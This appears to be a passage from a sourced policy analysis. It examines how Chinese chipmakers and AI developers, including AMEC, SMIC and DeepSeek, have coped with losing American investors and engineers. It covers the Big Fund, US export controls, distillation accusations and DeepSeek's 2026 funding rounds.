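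China has also created a national venture capital guidance fund for fields such as AI and quantum technology. It announced the fund in March 2025 and launched it on 26 December, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* entry. A national fund has less reason to insist on local investments, as the terms of the China SME Development Fund suggest. But managers in the 2019 experiment disliked central government investors most. It is too soon to judge the fund's results, because it is less than a year old and early-stage investments usually take several years to succeed or fail.

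Yap (October 2026) wrote in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that policy-driven funds were still known for favouring later-stage start-ups. Yap runs a finance company's Asian business and was arguing that founders should look for other kinds of funding, but the description fits how government-backed funds invested in 2018 and 2019. Fundraising has improved, and new Chinese venture funds registered in the first five months of 2026 totalled 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion), more than in all of 2025.

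### Which parts of an American investor's role they can fill

Guidance funds are best at financing companies that have already shown some promise. The Beijing and Shanghai city governments' funds backed Zhipu, and the central government's Big Fund has invested more in chip companies than venture firms could. A replacement rate close to 1 is plausible for a promising start-up that works in a favoured industry and is willing to meet the local government's conditions.

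State investors can also provide contacts within China. A city government can speed up permits, offer space in a technology park and introduce other investors. Chinese government agencies are major buyers of surveillance systems and business software, as Arnold points out, so a state shareholder may help a young AI company find its first large customer. An American fund could do little of this, but it had better contacts abroad.

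Government funds can also partly replace the credibility that a well-known investor brings. Private funds follow government ones into AI companies, much as a Zhuhai state investor followed Intel into Easy Tech. Colonnelli and colleagues asked 312 limited partners to rate hypothetical fund managers, and nothing raised a manager's rating more than already having government investors. Most of these limited partners had state owners, but the private ones had broadly similar preferences.

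Officials are not well suited to advising founders on management, but the state can pay someone else to do it, as the Hangzhou city government in effect did by investing in HongShan's yuan fund. A start-up can therefore get much the same advice as before, at public expense, if the fund manager accepts the government's conditions and the company is in a place and industry the government wants to support.

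Investors who will back an unproven company and accept the risk of losing everything are the hardest to replace. Government-backed funds made fewer first investments when the trade war began, and buy-back clauses can leave founders with debts they cannot pay. American investors made most of their Chinese AI deals in young companies. If they stop, start-ups with an ambitious idea, no revenue and no interest from a city government are the most likely to suffer.

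## The Big Fund and the loss of American chip engineers

Chipmaking helps separate the effects of money and know-how. Chinese chipmakers already had large sums from the state in October 2022, when the US government restricted the help that Americans could give them. If their progress depended mainly on money, losing the Americans should have done little harm. But the same rule also cut off American chipmaking machines, which makes it harder to tell how much of any harm came from losing the engineers.

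### The Big Fund's three phases

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the central government's fund for the chip industry. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019. According to Fortune (2024), the third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. That is more than three times what Americans invested in all Chinese start-ups in 2018, by Rhodium's count. However, these sums are registered capital, which shareholders pay in over several years.

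The money is mostly public. The Finance Ministry owns 17.4% of the third phase and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank owns 10.5% (TechNode, 2024), which works out at 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. The other 17 shareholders include state banks and local government investment companies. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase Three Commences* (2024) lists Guosheng among them, the Shanghai investor that helped rescue SenseTime's share offering.

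The first phase backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura, among others. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes it as a shift from plain state support to a more market-driven approach that the government hoped would also attract private investors. The second phase put more into SMIC's and YMTC's factories and also backed CXMT, which makes another kind of memory. By 2024 the greatest need was for chipmaking machines. Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III* reports that a main aim of the third phase is to develop Chinese ones, because export restrictions prevent foreign suppliers from selling China their best machines.

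Some of the money attracted corruption. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager. It also investigated several people at the company that managed the fund's investments. In 2025 Zhao Weiguo, who had run YMTC's former parent company, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. Caixin Global (2024) describes the fund's third phase as a reset after these cases.

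In January 2025 the Big Fund's third phase helped create the National AI Industry Investment Fund and supplied nearly all of its 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). That committed about a sixth of the chip fund's capital to AI. Beijing may have decided that AI mattered more, but the investment also suggests that the chip industry was not desperate for cash.

### Wuhan Hongxin, a factory that made no chips

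Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) shows that a well-funded chip project can fail badly when its owners know little about chips. Its founders, who had no record in the industry, set it up in 2017 with a local government as partner and announced a 128 billion yuan plan to make advanced processors. The Big Fund was not an investor. By the end of 2019 the project had reportedly spent about 15 billion yuan. It had also bought a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, and it soon pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out, the local government took over in late 2020, and the company dismissed its staff a few months later without having produced a chip.

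HSMC hired dozens of experienced engineers, along with Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive. Chiang, who lived in Silicon Valley, later expressed regret about working for TSMC's rivals in China, according to an article reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki. The engineers could not make up for owners who had promised money they did not have. An experienced chip investor might have spotted this before the first building went up. HSMC is therefore better evidence for the value of an investor's judgement than for the value of engineers.

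### The October 2022 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, runs the country's export controls. On 7 October 2022 it announced a rule that covered both chips and the means of making them. For chipmaking, BIS (2022) made three changes:

- Exports of certain advanced chipmaking machines to China now required a licence.
- So did any product covered by US export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory for use in making advanced chips.
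- "U.S. persons" needed a licence to help supply or service equipment for such a factory, even equipment that US export law did not otherwise cover.

"U.S. persons" includes American citizens wherever they live, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the factory belonged to a company from the United States or an allied country. It expected the main provision on people to produce five extra licence applications a year, compared with 50 for the new controls on machines. BIS either thought the rule affected few people or expected those affected to stop work instead of applying.

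The rule counted three kinds of chip as advanced: processors of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced process); DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less; and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells. Each threshold was close to what one Chinese company could already make in volume. An analysis published by the trade association WITA concluded that the thresholds seemed designed to stop SMIC, CXMT and YMTC from advancing.

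At first, many people thought the rule applied to almost any American in the industry. The regulation it amended restricts help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and defines support to include "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist a forbidden use. BIS narrowed the rule three weeks later in an FAQ, which The National Law Review's *BIS Issues First FAQs for Chinese Supercomputing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* summarizes. An American needed a licence to authorize a shipment to an advanced Chinese factory, to deliver it, or to service the equipment there. Clerical work was exempt, as was development or production work not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items. On that reading, an American who maintained SMIC's machines needed a licence, but one who helped design its manufacturing process might not.

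The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, further narrows the rule by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries, as long as no Chinese company owns a majority. It still mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that BIS has no comparable power over foreigners, so engineers from elsewhere can keep helping. One of them is SMIC's co-chief executive Liang Mong Song, a Taiwanese veteran of TSMC who is usually credited with SMIC's most advanced processes.

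### How companies reacted

American toolmakers acted before BIS explained its rules. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research started withdrawing their staff from YMTC within days, according to Bloomberg's report in TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. These engineers work in customers' factories and help fine-tune the machines. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of them and paused upgrades to installed equipment, SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports. ASML told its American staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers.

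The withdrawal cost the suppliers money too. According to S&P Global, Applied Materials estimated that the rules would reduce its sales in the current quarter by about $400 million, or roughly 6%.

Many chief executives, senior research managers and engineers at leading Chinese chip companies were Chinese people with American green cards or citizenship, according to Evertiq, a trade news site. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) reports that Naura told its American employees to stop research immediately. YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), which cites the Financial Times. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, had an American passport and had stepped down before the rule came out. South China Morning Post's *China’s top memory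 chip maker YMTC replaces CEO* says the reason was reportedly personal.

It is unclear how many people left for good. Thubron explains in *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* that early reports of engineers resigning all over the country were exaggerated, and that the clarification let some Americans stay. China's chip production fell by a record amount in August 2022, two months before the rule, though Thubron cites the fall as a sign that the restrictions were working.

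### AMEC after the rule

AMEC had a lot to lose from the rule. Its founder, Gerald Yin, had become an American citizen while working in Silicon Valley. In 2004, aged 60, he moved to Shanghai and started the company with 15 Silicon Valley engineers, according to Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). Yin and six of AMEC's other top managers and researchers were still Americans when the rule appeared, according to Wall Street Journal findings reported by Mezha.Media.

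The rule's restrictions on people were especially awkward for Chinese toolmakers. Controls on exports from the United States may not stop SMIC from buying a machine that AMEC builds in Shanghai. But an American executive who approved the sale, or an American engineer who repaired the machine in an advanced factory, would need a licence.

AMEC dealt with this mostly by changing people's jobs. Three important researchers with American citizenship gave up their core technical roles in August 2023, and two more senior engineers stopped leading technical work a month later but stayed at the company, according to *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (zhangxinyue, 2025). *AMEC senior executives with US citizenship resign, sparking concern* (Yang) names two Americans who resigned, both citing personal reasons. They were senior vice president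 Tuqiang Ni and technical expert Wei Yang. Yin kept his job and changed his nationality. AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022, gave no nationality for 2023, and listed him as Chinese for 2024. In January 2026 he announced he would sell some shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

AMEC said the researchers' departures from their roles would not significantly affect its work, though a listed company would be likely to say this. Its results since then show no obvious damage. Revenue rose 44.7% in 2024, to 9.07 billion yuan, and was 43.9% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. In November 2022, AMEC completed its first machine for depositing thin films, a new line of business. Its spending on research and development nearly doubled in 2024 to 2.45 billion yuan, or about $340 million, almost nine times the $38 million Walden had invested in the company over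 14 years. AMEC also said it now developed new machines in under two years, compared with three to five years previously.

Sales are a poor measure of what AMEC lost, though, because the rule that took away its American staff also hurt its main competitors, Lam and Applied Materials. Chinese factories that could no longer buy American etching machines had to look for a Chinese supplier, so AMEC could have sold more even if it had become technically weaker. The faster development times are better evidence, but they come from the company, and the extra research money may have hidden a loss of skill. Yin said in 2024 that the industry had reached "basic autonomy" in its supply chain, but admitted that Chinese technology was still not as good as foreign technology.

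### Chinese chipmaking since 2022

SMIC, YMTC and CXMT have all advanced since October 2022, when their prospects looked bad. Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*, a republished Caixin report, said that Lam had stopped supplying parts and machines and that its engineers had left China. It cited industry insiders who said that all three companies had production lines that could not run without certain American machines. The research firm TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) that YMTC's attempt to catch up might fizzle.

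| Company | Product | Around October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Processors | 14 nm in mass production, first 7 nm chips shipping | Third-generation 7 nm process in Huawei phones |
| YMTC | NAND flash | 128 layers in mass production, 232 planned | 294 layers in total by early 2025 |
| CXMT | DRAM | 19 nm in production, 17 nm in development | Fifth-generation process in mass production by September 2026 |

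The state-run Global Times gave the date of CXMT's latest process in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). Chinese memory makers have also started producing high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, but in early 2026 they were still at least a generation behind the best foreign products.

SMIC's progress is the best documented, because engineers outside the company have taken its chips apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes with a process called N+3. The closest wires on the chip are 32.5 nanometres apart, slightly closer than on Intel's newest laptop processors. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process, which entered production in 2020. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet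 (EUV) lithography machines that can print them in one. This makes production more complicated and the chips less efficient. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also concludes that N+3 is well short of the 5 nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

Extra passes leave more chances for error, so they tend to lower the yield, the share of chips that work. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected N+3 to have significant yield problems. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest Ascend AI processors had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. That is still low, and SMIC throws away more than half of the Ascend chips it makes. But improving yield takes long, careful adjustment of the machines, which American service engineers used to help with. The yield roughly doubled without them, which suggests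 that Chinese engineers had learned much of the job.

Volume remains a serious weakness. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The 2025 output overstates what SMIC could make, because Huawei was also using a stock of processors that TSMC had made. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Under that estimate, Huawei's production would still grow if Nvidia's increased more than about 2.4-fold over those two years.

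Each chip is also weaker. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that the 910C runs language models at an estimated 60% to 70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

Factory space, rather than money or customers, limits production. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to another Global Times article, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), though much of that income comes from older kinds of chips. Huawei and the AI chip designer Cambricon are taking over the Chinese market as Nvidia retreats, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). But both companies lack factory space. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026) reports that Huawei has 43% of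 SMIC's advanced capacity this year and Cambricon 11%, while 15 Chinese AI chip companies compete for the same production lines. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

### Lost people and lost machines

China's chipmakers have clearly kept advancing since the American engineers left, but they may have advanced more slowly than they would have otherwise. If so, it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to losing those engineers.

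BIS restricted machines and people in the same document. When Lam stopped work in China, its customers lost new machines, spare parts and the engineers who knew how to adjust the machines in the same week. A production line that then broke down might have needed a part, an engineer or both. It is also unclear why the engineers left. The Commerce Department had just put YMTC on a separate list of companies whose use of American goods officials could not verify, and Bloomberg could not establish whether suppliers withdrew because of that list or the new rule. The department added YMTC to the Entity List two months later.

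Other changes helped chipmakers in China. Rhodium found that Chinese companies stockpiled foreign machines on a large scale in the two years after the rule, and that the controls sped up China's effort to make its own. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 with machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones. YMTC worked with Chinese toolmakers to copy the Lam parts it needed most, the South China Morning Post reported. The third phase of the Big Fund began in the same period. Companies that lost American help therefore also gained money, a protected market and an urgent reason to learn, and their later results reflect both the loss and the gains.

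SMIC's pace suggests, if only roughly, that the lack of EUV machines slowed it more than the loss of American engineers. SMIC took over three years to go from its first 7 nanometre chips to N+3, which is still short of 5 nanometres. TSMC went from 7 to 5 in about two years, but it used EUV machines for the 5 nanometre process, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling those to China since 2019. Without them, SMIC would have been slow even if every American had stayed. The lack of EUV is enough to explain most of the delay, so little of it can be clearly attributed to the loss of engineers. This doesn't prove that the engineers were unimportant, since an experienced team might have found ways around the lack of EUV sooner.

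Chinese toolmakers allow a closer comparison. AMEC and its Chinese competitors all gained customers when American machines became unavailable, and all had trouble buying American parts, but some had many more American engineers than others. If those companies later brought out new machines more slowly than the rest, the loss of engineers would be the most likely cause. AMEC was among the companies most exposed to that loss, and its own figures show faster development, which is mild evidence against a large effect. A proper test would need launch dates and performance data for every company's machines, and would have to allow for the possibility that companies with American engineers were already better.

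### An engineer's know-how and an investor's advice

An engineer who has spent years on etching machines knows things that aren't in any manual, such as how a machine behaves when a seal starts to wear. The engineer applies this knowledge to the company's product every day, while an investor occasionally gives advice on hiring, customers and strategy. If either kind of help affects technical progress, the engineer's should affect it more, so the chip industry is a hard test of the claim that China can do without American know-how.

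So far the industry has done better on this test than many people expected, partly because the knowledge had already moved. Yin and his 15 colleagues had been training engineers in Shanghai for 18 years when the rule appeared, and those engineers kept what they had learned. AnnaLee Saxenian, a professor at Berkeley, says virtually everyone who built Taiwan's chip industry had ties to Silicon Valley and brought know-how back from there. AMEC might not exist if the US government had stopped Yin from leaving in 2004, but stopping his American colleagues from leading research in 2023 changed much less.

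A company likewise keeps what an investor taught it about how to run a business, but a fund that leaves stops introducing it to American customers. For both engineers and investors, k in the earlier formula is probably large when a company is new and shrinks as its staff learn. An investment ban that starts in 2025 therefore comes too late to deprive SMIC or AMEC of much, though it could deprive companies that have not started yet of more.

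Both kinds of restriction also depend on nationality, which people can change or work around. Yin regained Chinese citizenship and Sequoia's Chinese partners became HongShan, so their knowledge stayed in China. The chip rule was fairly mild once BIS had explained it, since AMEC could keep employing some of its Americans in other roles. Stronger rules might have done more damage, so the chip industry's recovery does not show that know-how in general is easy to replace.

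Most of the differences between AI software and chipmaking make lost American help easier to replace in AI. A chipmaker may wait weeks to learn from a batch of wafers whether a change worked, and its machines come from a few suppliers whose engineers understand them best. An AI developer can run small experiments in hours. It can also read other companies' papers and download their models and code for free.

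Chinese developers seem to have relied on this more as American restrictions tightened. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied, or "forked", public software projects for language models. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese-linked projects each gained 0.143 more forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also worked more on methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. Other events at the time could have caused some of this, and copying code does not necessarily lead to a better model. Still, the copying shows that AI developers have a source of know-how that chipmakers lack, because nobody publishes the complete process for making a 5 nanometre chip.

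The most valuable AI know-how is less open. Leading American developers no longer publish how they train their best models, and people who have worked on those models carry the details with them, as Yin did with etching. The outbound investment rules do not stop them from taking jobs at Chinese AI companies, and the October 2022 rule stops them only if their work supports weapons or military intelligence.

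## DeepSeek: from hedge-fund money to Chinese outside investors

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model made it famous worldwide in January 2025, took no outside investment for almost three years. Its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started. Its history can show whether a leading AI developer needs American investors at all when it has another rich backer. Because DeepSeek had no American investors to lose, the case offers no evidence of how well other investors replace them.

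### How a hedge fund paid for the chips

High-Flyer trades shares using mathematical models, and it began buying AI chips to improve those models. In 2020 it built a cluster of about 1,100 chips for a reported 200 million yuan. It built a second in 2021 for a reported 1 billion yuan, or about $155 million. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company's engineers, describes the second cluster as having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. High-Flyer already had its chips when the United States restricted A100 exports to China in 2022.

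Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. By then High-Flyer had spent more on one cluster than Chinese AI companies raised in the average deal with American participants that CSET counted.

DeepSeek might not have been able to raise venture capital anyway. In May 2023 Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that many venture investors were wary of funding research, because they needed to sell their shares eventually and wanted products soon. High-Flyer, which wasn't under that pressure, gave DeepSeek the kind of patient funding that dollar funds had given the first Chinese internet companies.

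In July 2024 Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. His claim implies that e, the response of progress to money in the earlier formula, was close to zero for DeepSeek. He was in a good position to know, since he controlled both the company and the hedge fund that paid for it, but few founders without such a fund could have said the same.

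In Huxiu's copy of a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang says that DeepSeek started with little money, few chips and no reputation. That was true compared with OpenAI or Google, but DeepSeek was far better equipped than other new Chinese companies.

### What V3 cost to train

Much of DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness rests on one figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). V3 is the language model on which DeepSeek later built R1. The company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China. The main training took 2,664,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

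2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The arithmetic is sound, and the number of hours is plausible for a model of this design. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, for each piece of text. The main training would have taken about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Even at a rental price of $4 an hour, the total would still be only about $11 million.

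The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek did not rent its chips by the hour. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure, not counting the building or the power supply.

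R1 needed further training on top of V3. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper in *Nature*, later put the cost of that stage at $294,000. That figure, too, covers only the last step of a much longer programme.

The best-known independent estimate of total spending is far higher. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. It thought they had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a much weaker chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, and some of the servers may have served High-Flyer's trading.

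Liang's own figure from 2026 is a partial check on the SemiAnalysis estimate. According to Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a summary of the same transcript, he said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips. An H20 does about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100. On that basis, SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips equal about 24,500 H100s, not far from Liang's number. But Liang spoke more than a year later, when DeepSeek should have had more chips, so that estimate may be somewhat too high.

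Even if SemiAnalysis overestimated the spending by half, getting to V3 cost about 200 times as much as the final run. A competitor that already has the chips, staff and experience could repeat the run for a few million dollars, while a new company would need closer to the larger sum. If that sum were $1.6 billion, it would equal about 5% of all the venture capital that Crunchbase counted in China in 2024.

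### Where the know-how came from

DeepSeek learned a great deal from published American research. Its first large language model mostly followed the design of Llama, which Meta had released openly. V3 uses only part of its network at a time, an approach Google researchers developed years earlier, and its training method borrows from a Meta paper on predicting several words at once. DeepSeek's engineers added important ideas of their own, such as a way to compress what the model keeps in memory while it writes. DeepSeek found its technical approach by reading papers and running experiments, without the kind of advisers from an American fund that Tim Fist described.

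DeepSeek's staff also came mostly from within China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the education and careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China. In 2024 Liang said that nobody on the team behind V2, the previous model, had returned from overseas. His statement is compatible with the study, which covers several papers and counts even short stays abroad.

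The study cannot show how much each person contributed. One researcher who had learned in California how to run large experiments might have taught dozens of colleagues. If that happened, some American know-how reached DeepSeek through people, which did not require an American shareholder.

Liang believes the talent gap has almost closed. He told the investors that the people building AI in the two countries were essentially "the same group" (Zheng 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*). He had an obvious reason to tell investors this, but he also argued that any remaining gap comes from the shortage of computing power, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. If he is right, export controls on chips slow the growth of China's know-how as well as the training of its models, and do so more directly than an investment ban could.

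### The dispute over American models' outputs

American companies accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is often cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

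OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies that used fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek's exchanges targeted Claude's reasoning, and that some had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training.

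The exchanges contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in V3's main training, but their number is larger relative to the 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used to teach V3 to follow instructions. Carefully chosen answers can matter a good deal at that stage, so the small number of exchanges does not show how much DeepSeek gained. Anthropic could also count only exchanges from accounts it had linked to DeepSeek.

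DeepSeek's researchers answered part of the accusation during the peer review of the *Nature* paper, denying that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models, but said these pages came from ordinary web crawling. Other laboratories have reproduced parts of R1's method, which supports the claim that copying was unnecessary but does not show whether DeepSeek copied anything.

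The US government took up the accusation in September 2026, when three security agencies named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). According to Reuters (November 2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Huxiu also notes that the industry has no consensus on its importance.

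If the accusers are right, DeepSeek depends more on American know-how than its published papers suggest. But it would have got that know-how through customer accounts, and an American investor could have added little. To restrict this channel, American developers have to control who uses their models.

### The first outside investors

DeepSeek relied entirely on High-Flyer's balance sheet until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). It opened its first outside round in April and closed it in June, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), of which Liang himself contributed about 20 billion. A source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said the round valued DeepSeek at roughly 400 billion yuan, though other estimates were as low as 325 billion.

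The terms gave the investors very little power. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* reports that they had to invest in a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than in DeepSeek itself. They received no votes in the company and may not sell for five years. In return, they got some financial information and the right to invest early in later rounds. DeepSeek also asked each fund to identify its limited partners, so it would know who would own the shares.

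The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the Big Fund had helped create, was the one exception. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights, and is not subject to the lock-up. Its stake of about 0.25% is too small to decide anything, but the Chinese government has many ways to influence a company without owning it.

These terms left the investors with the risk of waiting and Liang with control, the reverse of the buy-back clauses that other Chinese founders have had to accept. Yuan investors can evidently be patient when a company is famous enough to insist on it. Some investors still refused. One Chinese investor told Liu (2026, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*) that his firm had turned down an invitation because DeepSeek disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could eventually sell.

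None of the named investors is American, but two have American roots. IDG Capital began in the 1990s as the Chinese venture business of an American publisher. Monolith's co-founder Cao Xi used to be a partner at Sequoia's Chinese arm. Their experience of American venture capital stayed in China, much as HongShan's did. But under DeepSeek's terms, they could do little with it beyond offering advice, which Liang could ignore.

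### Did the second round close?

DeepSeek began a second funding round in July 2026, a month after the first closed. It raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion, then to about 100 billion. By late October, The Information had reported a total of 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion.

The round closed in November. Company records published that month show a new shareholder in DeepSeek, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, with 31 new partners. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang Xiaoxiao, 2026) lists the new partners' shares, and *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (Eastmoney, 2026) reports that the deal had been completed. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the investors again received no voting rights.

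Neither DeepSeek nor the filing gives the amount, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) points out. But the partners' shares make the reported total believable. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan and owns 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion yuan. With that total, nearly all the other partners' shares also work out to round sums, such as 8 billion yuan for the state-owned phone company China Mobile. The second column of figures below uses this method.

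| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (battery maker) and affiliates | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |
| Loyal Valley and Shixiang (investment firms) | 3 | 7 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | – |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
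| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Others | – | 48 |
| Total | 51 | 104.5 |

*DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (Yang Liang, 2026) reports that state investors supplied about 27% of the second round, or about 28 billion yuan, compared with 2% of the first. Private companies and funds still provided most of the money, some of it from outside the technology industry. The 13 listed companies that invested through Monolith's fund include a bubble-tea chain and a gold miner.

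DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. Yang Xiaoxiao reports that it rejected one institution that several fund managers had wanted as a limited partner, and that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through this kind of partnership. DeepSeek also preferred investors whose businesses could work with its own, and some of the internet companies in the round plan to work with it. These partners can provide customers and contacts inside China, two of the intangible benefits that American investors used to offer.

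CITIC Securities is also preparing DeepSeek to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange's section for technology companies. In September CITIC was still examining DeepSeek's books, and the two had not signed the formal agreement that starts the process, according to JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reports that DeepSeek aims to apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and list in 2027. Once DeepSeek lists, the exemption for publicly traded shares would probably let Americans buy its shares.

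### Why DeepSeek wanted the money

DeepSeek's most urgent reason for raising outside money was to keep its staff. Liang told the investors that a stable team was the one thing he could not give up, and that the risk of losing it had fallen a good deal after employees received share options with the financing. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so it is worth more if outside investors have shown what they would pay for them. But in September 2026 another JRJ report said that ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek then had about 300 employees and planned to recruit 150 more.

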